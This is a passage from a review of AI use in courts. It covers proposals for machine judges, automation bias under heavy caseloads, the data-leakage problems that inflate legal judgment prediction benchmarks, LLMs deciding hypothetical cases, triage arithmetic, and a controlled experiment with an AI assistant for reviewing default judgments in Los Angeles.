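This program would write an opinion for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive, rather than predict rulings, so it would supply the legal reasons that Bex and Prakken ask for. It would start by assisting judges. If judges almost never had to change its drafts and it also passed the blind test, the court would let it decide cases, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops checking every brief. Businesses could try it first in arbitration, where the parties agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling. Volokh says that machine judges in US federal courts would need a constitutional amendment, and suggests that a human council could review the most controversial rulings.

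Volokh therefore recommends the path from assistance to replacement that critics fear. But judges who rarely change a program's drafts may have found the program reliable or may have stopped reading the drafts. The blind test avoids this problem because it does not depend on busy judges. The panel would still need the full case file, since a persuasive opinion can omit the fact that should have decided the case.

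Kieffaber (2026) goes further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, arguing that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute as written, have to welcome machine judges. Kieffaber imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a state LLM applies them. People could also ask the LLM for an advisory opinion before they act.

### Time pressure and the suggested answer

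Volokh was writing about software that did not yet exist. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, says that LLMs can now read both sides' filings and competently draft a ruling, and that overburdened courts will probably be unable to resist using them.

The judges with the largest backlogs have the least time to check such drafts. An Indian district judge with 2,200 pending cases who works 48 hours a week for 46 weeks a year would have about one hour per case, including hearings, to clear them all within a year.

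Disagreeing with software can also take more effort than agreeing with it. Some systems in China show judges similar past cases and issue an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed outcome differs greatly from past data, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Regulate AI* (2023). Bex and Prakken expect that if courts tell judges to consult a predictor, the judges will feel pressure to treat its answer as correct and will think less hard about the case.

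Algosoc's *AI in the justice sector* (2024), a report on a Dutch roundtable, describes a similar warning from law professor Lokke Moerel that the line between assisted and automated decisions is thin. Moerel cited an EU ruling that safeguards against automated decisions can apply even when a person takes the final step. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on the EU's AI Act, concludes that overseeing high-risk tools is too big a task to leave solely to the judges who use them.

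Defenders of the tools can answer that overloaded courts already take shortcuts. Volokh describes how some courts send simple-looking appeals to staff attorneys, who draft decisions for a panel of judges. An LLM that wrote those drafts would mainly replace the staff attorneys. It might even ease the pressure by giving judges more time for difficult cases. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect every court that relies on it, while a staff attorney's blind spot affects only that attorney's cases.

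The objection is also weak against software that does not suggest an answer. Moerel urged courts to distinguish tools that influence decisions from everyday tools that remove bottlenecks. Dutch courts, for example, were considering using AI to group similar traffic-fine cases.

If time pressure has the effect critics describe, judges with more pending cases should catch fewer of the software's errors. A court could test this by inserting mistakes into drafts for closed cases and asking judges with heavy and light caseloads to review them within their normal working time. If the busiest judges caught as many mistakes as the others, the claim would fail. The test should include drafts by human clerks, because busy judges may miss the clerks' mistakes just as often.

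### Frozen law and repeated mistakes

Judges sometimes develop the law by reading an old rule in a new way. Critics argue that software trained on past rulings can't do this, so the law will stop developing if judges follow the software. At the Algosoc roundtable, the technology lawyer Hans Graux gave the example of climate cases, in which people ask courts to decide what existing human rights require governments to do about climate change. Earlier rulings contain little guidance on that question.

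Past rulings also contain mistakes, and using the software can make those mistakes harder to see. Suppose judges working alone would disagree with 20% of a tool's predictions, but change their minds in half of those cases after seeing the prediction. The tool's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, although the software has not improved. If developers then retrain it on the new rulings, it learns partly from decisions that its own predictions changed. Bex and Prakken describe the extreme case, in which every judge follows the tool, its accuracy reaches 100%, and the predicted outcome comes to count as the legally correct one.

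In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expect AI to also change what people want from courts. They expect its efficiency and apparent impartiality to favour "codified justice", the uniform application of set rules, over "equitable justice", in which a judge makes a moral judgment about the particular case.

In response, Volokh proposes replacing machine judges about every three years and having a panel of people test the new versions. If public values had changed, the panel could choose a program that reflected the change. Volokh adds that human judges often hold on to values they learned decades ago. Trial judges are also usually supposed to follow higher courts, so their job often requires repeating settled law.

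The danger depends on the type of tool. A predictor trained on old outcomes has to learn a new rule from new rulings, whereas an LLM with document search can use a new statute on the day it takes effect. But the LLM may still draft the conventional answer by default. A judge who wants to depart from that answer would then have to write the reasoning without help instead of accepting a finished text.

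Researchers can test whether the tool freezes the law by measuring how long lower courts keep applying an old rule after a supreme court overturns it. The claim would gain support if courts with the tool took longer to change than similar courts without it, or if their judges became less likely to adopt new interpretations that survive appeal. If neither happened, there would be little reason to fear this effect.

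### Being heard and getting reasons

People accept a court's decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) uses psychological research on this effect to argue against relying on AI for judicial decisions. In laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, participants considered outcomes fairer when the parties had more control over presenting their evidence and arguments, regardless of who won. Tom Tyler later identified four things people look for in a legal procedure: a chance to speak, an authority trying to be fair, respectful treatment, and neutrality.

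A drafting tool does not have to take any of these away. If a judge listens to both sides and then has software write up the decision, the parties have still been heard. But a judge who reads only a summary may never see a party's main argument.

Parties also need reasons they can challenge. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that challenging a decision helps to correct errors, and that being able to do so respects a litigant's dignity even when the outcome stays the same. Both benefits depend on what the litigant learns about the software. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, gives only a general explanation of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses an LLM to assess whether cases have legal merit, gives reasons for each result.

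Case-specific reasons are more useful to a litigant, but they may be plausible without accurately describing what the model did. A losing party could then refute the stated reason without addressing whatever produced the result. Beekhof and de Kluiver, in *AI en rechtspraak*, raise a related question about each side's right to respond to what the court relies on. For example, if software suggests a legal point that neither party raised, the parties can respond only if the judge tells them about it.

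Volokh thinks machines could do better than judges at giving reasons for decisions. Courts are too busy to explain every ruling, and judges often decide a motion in one line. A machine would have to justify each decision in writing, because people would have no other basis for trusting it. Human judges can also give reasons that differ from their real motives. But a party at a hearing can watch how a human judge reacts and try to correct a misunderstanding right away.

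Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, concludes from legal analysis and case studies in five countries that public trust declines when court systems are opaque or when courts delegate decisions without control. To measure the effect on litigants, researchers could ask losing parties, in courts with and without a tool, whether they felt that the judge had considered their case. The survey would miss the harm if nobody had told the parties about the software, so researchers should also check what share of written judgments answer the losing side's main argument. If that share fell after a court adopted the tool, critics would have strong evidence, and if it rose, their objection would be much weaker.

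### Delay and inconsistent judges also deny justice

Peeraer (2026), in *Can we soon leave our justice system to AI judges?*, quotes people who were already calling justice slow, expensive and unpredictable in 1789. The same article of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees both a hearing within a reasonable time and an independent and impartial tribunal. Someone who waits ten years for a hearing has therefore lost part of the right to a fair trial, even if the judge is careful.

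Peluso Lopes, a critic of judicial AI, acknowledges that it could help courts clear backlogs made up largely of simple, low-value cases. Metikoš and van Domselaar, who are also critics, write that legal theorists have paid too much attention to ideal procedures and too little to the actual state of the justice system.

Judges are also inconsistent. Peluso Lopes reviews evidence that bias affects bail, the assessment of witnesses and sentencing. Volokh adds that judges may favour lawyers who are their friends or campaign donors, and that a machine could avoid such prejudices. Peluso Lopes replies that AI has its own biases, which can be harder to detect and can spread further.

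Requiring every judge to follow the same predictor would make their decisions consistent, but that alone doesn't settle the dispute, because a rule that tenants always lose would also be consistent. Bex and Prakken point out that the goal in law is for similar cases to be decided alike, and that a judge can't tell from a bare prediction which cases are similar. A program that reads only text may miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law.

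The argument from delay is stronger, but it holds only if the tool shortens the wait. If new filings use up the time saved, parties bear the risk of a less careful decision and still wait as long as before. Shorter waits would support the argument if independent reviewers didn't consider a larger share of decisions wrong. Appeals alone are a poor measure of errors, because many people with good grounds for appeal can't afford one.

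Courts could also let the parties decide whether speed is worth the risk. Graux suggested a system that would propose settlements based on similar past cases, in areas where the case law is long-standing and uniform. Either party could refuse the proposal and go to court as usual.

### From saved hours to fewer judges

Volokh counts lower salary costs as an advantage and expects legislatures to justify buying the software with the money it saves on staff attorneys. Critics fear that governments will apply the same reasoning to judges' posts.

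In Germany, assistance could turn into replacement through Pebb§y, the formula that states use to calculate how many judges they need. It is based on how long different types of case take, and the German judges' association says the next survey of working time is due in 2027 (DRB, 2025). If software let each judge handle 9% more cases, a state with 1,000 judges would need only 917 for the same caseload. If judges spent enough time checking the software's work to reduce the gain to 5.6%, the state would need 947. If the survey took place while judges were skipping those checks, the state would therefore cut about 30 posts too many, and the remaining judges would have no time to start checking.

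Checking is also easy to overlook because closed cases are easier for a ministry to count than drafts a judge has really read. Hildebrandt (2023) warns that framing law in terms of efficiency puts "what is countable over what counts".

Recent budgets provide little evidence that governments are already cutting judges because of AI. Austria's 2025–26 budget plan included no additional posts for judges, although judges' associations estimated that about 200 were missing. Österreichische Richterzeitung's *Weniger ist mehr!* (2025) attributed the lack of new posts to the general state of public finances. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament described AI as a source of savings, but the debate was about a part of the budget that covered parliament and the administrative courts.

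A speaker in Bavaria's state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag (2026), presented more staff and more digital technology as parts of the same plan, which included 15 new posts for criminal judges and 135 for prisons. A separate motion in the Landtag used the Pebb§y formula to help make the case for 50 more judges, on the grounds that several other states had already reached or exceeded the staffing level that the formula recommends.

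Needing fewer judges is not always a bad result. If software really does part of the work, a court might serve people better by using the money saved to hire clerks or bailiffs. In countries such as India, where many judicial posts are vacant, a government could leave those posts unfilled rather than dismiss judges, and the public would be less likely to notice.

Researchers could test the claim by comparing the number of working judges per 1,000 new cases over several budgets in courts that adopted a tool and similar courts that did not. A larger fall in the courts with the tool would support the claim, especially if budget papers cited the time saved. In Germany, an early sign will be whether the 2027 survey counts the time judges need to check the software's output.

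## Tests of judgment prediction on past cases

Researchers usually test judgment prediction on cases that courts have already decided, because they can check the predictions immediately. Many papers report accuracy above 90%, but most of these scores come from tests on text that a judge wrote along with the decision. Scores fall sharply when the software uses only documents written before the decision.

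### How researchers build and score a predictor

The raw material is a collection of published judgments. Feng, Li and Ng (2022), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe six widely used collections, the largest of which holds about 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases. Researchers then work in five steps:

1. They label each judgment with its outcome, such as "appeal granted" or "appeal dismissed".
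2. They delete the passage that announces the outcome.
3. They set some of the cases aside for testing.
4. They train a model on the remaining cases, so that it learns which words or features go with which outcome. With an LLM they can skip the training and simply ask for a ruling.
5. They run the model on the test cases and compare its answers with what the courts decided.

*Accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model gets right. It can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the others. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, collected 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The child was to live with the mother in 67% of them, with the father in 22%, and with each in turn in the rest. A program that always answered "mother" would be 67% accurate on these cases.

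The *F1 score* exposes this trick. For each outcome, *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the actual cases with that outcome that the model finds. F1 combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The "mother" program has a precision of 67% and a recall of 100% for mothers, which gives an F1 of 80%. Its F1 is zero for the other two outcomes. The unweighted average of the three F1 scores, called macro F1, is 27%.

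An F1 score can mislead if it covers only one outcome. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022), a model had an F1 score of about 75% on positive outcomes, where the court accepted a claim, and about 10% on negative ones.

To interpret accuracy figures, readers also need to know how often a simple guess would be right and how the researchers defined the outcomes. Zambrano notes that always predicting a win for the party that brought the case to the US Supreme Court is right nearly 68% of the time, so the models that reach 70% add little. A Taiwanese model was 81% accurate at predicting sentences, but one of its three categories combined acquittals with prison terms of under four months.

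### The 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) drew wide attention to the field. The study used 584 cases, and in half of them the court had found that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The model predicted outcomes from short sequences of words and from topics, and was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The court's description of the facts was the most useful part of the text for prediction.

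According to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, the researchers suggested that courts could eventually use such a model to prioritize cases where a violation seems very likely. Aletras did not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers, but thought it could help them spot patterns quickly.

The test could not show whether this kind of triage would work. Half of the test cases were well founded, which is not true of new applications. The model's input also came from descriptions of the facts that the court published with its judgments, and no such description is available to someone sorting new applications.

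### Most "predictions" use text from the judgment

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 of them (7%) tested their software on information available before the judgment, and seven of those 12 used text. Three more papers may have used such information, but their data are private. The other 156 used unsuitable data, in most cases the "facts" section of the judgment itself.

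The facts section of a judgment can reveal the outcome. Suppose a tenant claims to have paid the March rent in cash and the landlord denies it. If the judgment states as a fact that the tenant did not pay, the judge has already decided whom to believe. Judges also leave out facts that turned out not to matter, and they may describe the others in a way that fits the result.

A model can sometimes predict a decision from its wording alone, without learning any law. Models have reached accuracy of up to 98.6% on decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court, and Zambrano suspects that they did so by picking up drafting habits. The court typically introduces the losing argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal, and writes "alors que" when it overturns the lower ruling.

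An earlier article that Medvedeva co-wrote, *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), separates three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction.

| Task | What the software reads | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The judgment, including statements of the result | The software can find the result in the text |
| Outcome-based categorisation | The judgment with the result removed | The software can infer the result from the judge's own account |
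| Outcome forecasting | Only material from before the judgment | The software can predict a decision |

The 12 papers with suitable data did forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride do not say how many of the others did identification and how many did categorisation. Both tasks can be useful, for instance for sorting an archive of old rulings, but neither helps with a pending case.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, measured how much predictions in European human rights cases depend on which description of the facts a model uses. Their best model had an F1 of 92% with the facts from final judgments, but 64% with the facts that the court had published soon after receiving the application.

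Other forecasting studies that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed also had modest results:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The European court's summaries of pending applications | 75% in one study, 65–68% in a later one |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% |
| Complaints | 61% |
| US Supreme Court cases, with features coded by experts | 70% |
| The same features plus the oral argument | 74% |
| Asylum cases, with features that included weather and news trends | up to 79% |

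The asylum study had the highest score partly because it used information that no judge could cite as a reason.

Even the European summaries come too late to help the registry decide which new applications to open first. The court writes them only after accepting an application, and only for some cases. They could still help applicants decide whether to settle.

Medvedeva and McBride recommend a more reliable test, in which researchers collect pending cases, record their predictions and wait for the courts to rule. They warn that inflated scores may lead courts to adopt software that does not work. ADELE, the pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases, has a website where anyone can type in a claim and receive a prediction, but its developers did not train or test the system on claims written by users.

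### The Indian benchmarks

Indian researchers often present judgment prediction as a response to the backlog. Nair and Anish (2026) write that predicting the outcome of appeals could help courts prioritise them. Their system, Vichara, uses an LLM to predict whether an appeal succeeded and explain why.

Vichara's developers compared its predictions with those of INLegalLlama, a model that other researchers released together with NyayaAnumana, a collection of more than 700,000 Indian cases. On 3,044 appeals from the Supreme Court and the High Courts, Vichara had a macro F1 of 81.5% and INLegalLlama 76.0%. On a second set of only 56 cases, Vichara scored 80.3% and INLegalLlama 72.0%. Vichara got 45 of those 56 cases right, and with so few cases, each one is worth almost two percentage points.

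These scores measure how well Vichara identifies the outcome of an appeal from a document that already contains the ruling, not how well it forecasts. Vichara takes a document from a decided appeal and labels each sentence as a fact, an argument, a precedent, the court's reasoning or its ruling. It then extracts the points the court decided and the last sentence labelled as the ruling, and the LLM uses these to summarise the ruling. The "prediction" comes from comparing this summary with what the appellant asked for. When Nair and Anish removed the step that extracts the decided points, the macro F1 fell by about ten percentage points. A tool like this could help a lawyer digest old judgments, but it cannot predict a pending appeal this way because there is no ruling to summarise.

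In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tried to predict judgments from information closer to what a judge has at the start of a case. They first gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early LLM, only the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases, then added other material step by step.

| Material given to GPT-3.5 Turbo | F1 |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 69.5% |
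| Plus statutes and precedents | 69.6% |
| Plus the lower court's ruling | 71.7% |
| Plus the lawyers' arguments | 73.7% |

Asking the model to reason step by step raised the last figure to 74.0%. The researchers compare this with a 94% agreement rate among legal experts. Removing the court's reasoning makes the test harder and more realistic, but the facts still came from finished judgments, so scores would probably be lower on new cases.

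Newer LLMs would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but a higher score on these cases would be hard to interpret. The judgments date from 1947 to 2020 and are freely available online, so a model may have seen the outcomes in training. A fair test of a current LLM needs cases decided after its training ended, or cases that nobody has published.

These tests also cover only the Supreme Court and the High Courts. Most of India's backlog is in the district courts, so even a perfect predictor of appeals to the higher courts would leave most pending cases unaffected.

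### Copying the habits of one judge

Zambrano used the French custody rulings to test whether knowing which judge is deciding improves predictions. An LLM extracted features from each judgment, such as what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse and how far apart the parents lived. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the other judges' rulings.

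The best judge-specific model had a macro F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The higher figure comes from a single run on one judge's 63 test rulings, of which the model got 60 right. In a second run, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, it got 57 right and its F1 fell to 86.54%. The general model scored 88.59% on the same 63 rulings in that run, so this judge's cases seem to have been easy for any model to predict.

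The results for all 13 judges are better evidence. With one learning method, the judge-specific model beat the general one on its own judge's cases for all 13 judges. With each of the two other methods, it did so for 9. The judge-specific models usually did worse on other judges' cases. One scored 83.5% on its own judge's rulings and 69.7% on another judge's. Zambrano also cites a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time, about as often as some of the models given summaries of the applications.

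These findings suggest that the choice of judge affects the result, though part of the difference may come from the kinds of case each judge receives. Some of the features are the judge's own findings, such as whether a parent is fit to care for the child. A model that takes them from the judgment has an advantage it would not have before the hearing.

A model that learns one judge's habits will also repeat whatever is arbitrary about them. In an asylum study that Zambrano describes, a model's F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8% when the researchers limited the data to six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did. The model was most accurate where the result depended most on which judge an applicant got.

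If a court gave each judge a model that predicts that judge's own decisions, judges would probably agree with the software very often, whether or not they had looked at the case again. A general model would instead move every judge's decisions towards the average.

A custody model can also score well on average while giving abuse too little weight in the rare cases where abuse should decide the outcome. The LLM had found abuse by the father in only about 7% of rulings. Removing the features on abuse, neglect, addiction and parental fitness barely changed most of the models' scores, while removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered them a lot.

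French law forbids reusing judges' names to analyse or predict how individual judges rule, with penalties of up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words.

### LLMs that decide cases themselves

An LLM can also decide a case directly instead of predicting what a court would do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges gave little weight to the precedent and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o's rulings followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, much as law students' rulings had in the same experiment.

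Posner and Saran's second test, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute and repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court has set her damages for pain and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

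Wyoming courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a clear rule, while South Dakota courts must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, a looser standard. For the experiment, that state was assumed to be the one where both people lived. The experiment also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

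GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges gave it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the six other models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the two at 50%, always chose the state where the parties lived, which was right under the South Dakota standard and wrong under the Wyoming rule.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges is probably smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, because the legal materials allow exceptions. With each group of judges weighted equally, about 77% followed the clear Wyoming rule and 45% followed the standard as the designers read it. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Some may have been avoiding a result they considered unjust, since only 31% applied the damages cap, when 46% should have under the designers' reading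 of the law.

Posner and Saran leave open whether the stricter approach makes GPT-5 a better or worse judge, but it would make GPT-5 a poor predictor of human rulings. If GPT-5 had always given the designers' answer, it would have matched the human judges only 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. An LLM can therefore apply the law well and still predict rulings badly, so a court buying software needs to know which of the two abilities the vendor tested.

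The result comes from a single hypothetical case, and running one model 25 times is more like asking the same person 25 times than asking 25 people. The consistency is still notable. Posner and Saran cite a study in which older LLMs gave inconsistent answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly, some of them on up to half of the questions.

A fixed set of documents also can't show whether an LLM favours the side with the more skilful lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having AI advocates of differing ability argue before 20 configurations of LLM judges. The question matters in courts where only one side has a lawyer.

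The most important limit for backlogs is that the model received written findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the relevant legal texts. A real court would still have to hold the hearings that establish the facts before it could use an LLM this way.

### What accuracy means for a queue

Suppose a court has 1,000 applications, of which 100 are well founded, and uses software to decide which to hear first. The software flags 80% of the well-founded applications (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

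| | Well founded | Not well founded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, heard first | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged, heard last | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Fewer than a third of the flagged applications are well founded, because there are 900 weak applications and only 100 strong ones, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. The software is 80% accurate overall, but a program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate without finding any of the strong applications.

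The flags still help most people with good cases. If the court decides 20 applications a week, it needs 50 weeks to finish them all, whatever the order. In random order, the average wait is 25 weeks. If the software sets the order, the 80 well-founded applications at the front wait 6.5 weeks on average, and the 20 at the back wait 31.5. The average for all well-founded applications falls to 11.5 weeks, while the average for the others rises to about 26.5.

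If a court receives more applications than it decides and always takes newly flagged ones first, it may never reach the rest, including those from the 20 people at the back. Staff would also have trouble finding the mistakes, since only one in 37 of the unflagged applications is well founded. A limit on how long any application can wait would protect these people without requiring anyone to find them.

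Given the forecasting results so far, 80% is optimistic. At 70% sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag 340 applications and put 30 well-founded ones at the back of the queue. At 90%, it would flag 180 and put 10 at the back.

To reduce the total work, the court has to spend less time on the applications it doesn't flag. If it gives them a short review that takes a quarter of the usual time, the work falls from 1,000 full reviews to the equivalent of 445, and the court finishes in about 22 weeks. The saving comes from examining 740 applications less closely, so the court would save as much time if it picked the 260 applications for full review by lottery.

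The software's accuracy determines which applications get the short review. With the software, 20 well-founded applications would get it, compared with about 74 under the lottery. Tests on past cases can therefore help a court estimate how many people a triage system would harm, provided the software was given only the information the registry would have had. The tests can't show how much time the court would save, because that depends on how long each review takes. They also can't show whether judges would still catch the 20 well-founded applications during the short review.

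## Experiments comparing decisions with and without machine advice

To learn how a machine's advice affects people's decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it. If they randomly choose which cases come with advice, a difference in results probably comes from the advice. Such experiments can show whether advice makes people faster or more accurate, and how often it causes mistakes they would have avoided without it. The most detailed experiments involve debt cases in Los Angeles and bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah.

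### An audit of human review in Los Angeles

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a trial. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to document each debt, and court staff have to check the documents because the defendant isn't there to challenge them.

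In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three trained law students separately checked each file against a list of legal requirements, and the audit used the majority view.

| Defect | Share of cases | What the court should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claim filed too late, no valid sworn declaration, or no proof of who has owned the debt | 4% | Refused the judgment |
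| Plaintiff requested more than the original complaint allowed | 10% | Reduced the amount |
| Other missing or unsupported details | 32% | Required an amended filing |

The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. In a sample of 92 requests, six had a defect that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 for failing these requirements.

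The court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each request. The average file has 55 pages, so reading all of it in that time would allow less than five seconds per page. The audit's reviewers took 14.1 minutes per case. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 of these requests a year, which would take about 7,050 hours at the reviewers' pace, compared with 2,000 hours now. The difference is roughly the work of three full-time employees.

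Staff had reviewed these files, and the judgments were formally the court's own, but the review stopped none of the six worst requests. The plaintiff's paperwork in effect determined the result, which comes close to replacing the judge in practice, even without software. A tool for this court would only have to improve on a four-minute check.

### How the Default Assistant works

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a program called the Default Assistant. It handles each legal requirement in six steps:

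1. Software converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text and stores each page separately.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages that best match the question, such as when the debtor last paid.
3. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, picks out the quotations and tables that matter.
4. Text-matching software looks for each one in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact wording, and discards any it cannot find.
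5. The model uses the remaining passages to label the requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation with citations.
6. A reviewer reads the recommendation, can open the cited page with the passage highlighted, and decides.

Step 4 keeps invented quotations out of the evidence, but it does not help if the search missed the important page or the model misread a genuine passage. For example, a plaintiff must state the date of the last payment in the complaint and support it with evidence in a sworn declaration, so a correct quotation from the complaint shows only that the plaintiff stated a date.

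The developers also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently by race or gender. They replaced the names in 155 case files with names that people associate with particular groups. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups, probably because the questions concern dates, amounts and documents.

### The experiment with 66 law students

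Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. The website counted any requirement the student had not reached in that time as satisfied. The results compare 204 case reviews from each group, or 408 in total, about half the 792 that 66 students would produce by reviewing 12 cases each.

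Students with the assistant judged about 93.7% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88.4% for students without it. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
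| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for a fact, because checking a cited date is easier than finding one. The assistant saved less time on tracing the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning.

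Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid requests. In the category of fixable errors, students alone accepted 69% of the valid cases, and students with the assistant accepted 82%. Evidence on the most serious defects is limited. Of 11 reviews in which the student should have refused judgment altogether, students alone got eight right and students with the assistant got nine. The assistant helped more with inflated claims, where correct rejections rose from 11 to 17 out of 18.

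The assistant alone was right on about 92.7% of requirements, one percentage point less than the students who used it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the assistant improved the students' work, but only weak evidence that students using it did better than the assistant alone.

### When the assistant was wrong

Automation bias can only show up when the advice is wrong, so Worledge and colleagues looked at the assistant's mistakes. They counted the cases in which a student accepted a wrong recommendation but a student working without the assistant judged the same requirement correctly. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

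The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but were only slightly more accurate than it was, so they must also have overruled it in a fair number of cases where it was right.

The counts are too small to estimate a reliable rate of automation bias. The assistant was wrong on about 7% of requirements, or roughly 100 of the 1,428 decisions in each group. Students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 address defects, one fewer than students without it. Each group missed three of the six cases that lacked proof of who had owned the debt, a defect that should prevent a judgment.

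The students also worked under better conditions than court staff. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and they used the assistant for only one four-hour session. People who use a tool for months and find it nearly always right may come to trust it more. But court attorneys have far more experience with these files and might notice errors that students miss.

Students using the assistant took about 4.3 minutes on the seven requirements, slightly longer than the court's attorneys spend now. The court might therefore gain accuracy rather than speed. If managers expected attorneys to cut their current four minutes by 26%, the attorneys would have about three minutes per case and might stop opening the cited pages. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court that could show whether this happens.

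A tool may save time without recommending an answer. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting important passages cut their review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting carries less risk of automation bias because the reader still draws the conclusion. However, a reader may overlook a passage that the software did not mark.

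### Dutch traffic-fine appeals

In the Netherlands, researchers tested an AI system for traffic fine appeals, with legal experts as participants. Manuella van der Put, a senior judge in East Brabant, designed the system as part of a doctoral project. It extracts the facts of an appeal, checks whether the driver met the deadline and paid the required deposit, and finds similar cases. It then suggests the most common outcome among them, according to Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022). The system could not apply the law to an individual case, and no court was using it at the time.

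Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024) helped develop the system and studied it through interviews, observation and a user experiment, reported in *Justitia ex machina*. They compared decisions by the system, by legal experts using it and by experts working without it, and found that using the system changed the experts' decisions. They concluded that such systems work best as support for a human decision-maker, and that the procedure for traffic-fine appeals could reduce some of the risks.

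A system's advice can make decisions better or worse. If it flagged a missed deadline that an expert had overlooked, it would correct an error. But if seven out of ten similar appeals had failed, the system would suggest rejecting all ten, and an expert who followed it would wrongly reject the three that deserved to succeed. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need an independent judgment of which appeals should have succeeded.

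### Risk scores at bail hearings in Wisconsin

Researchers have studied machine advice to working judges most closely in US bail decisions. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to demand a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to give the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the results into a recommendation.

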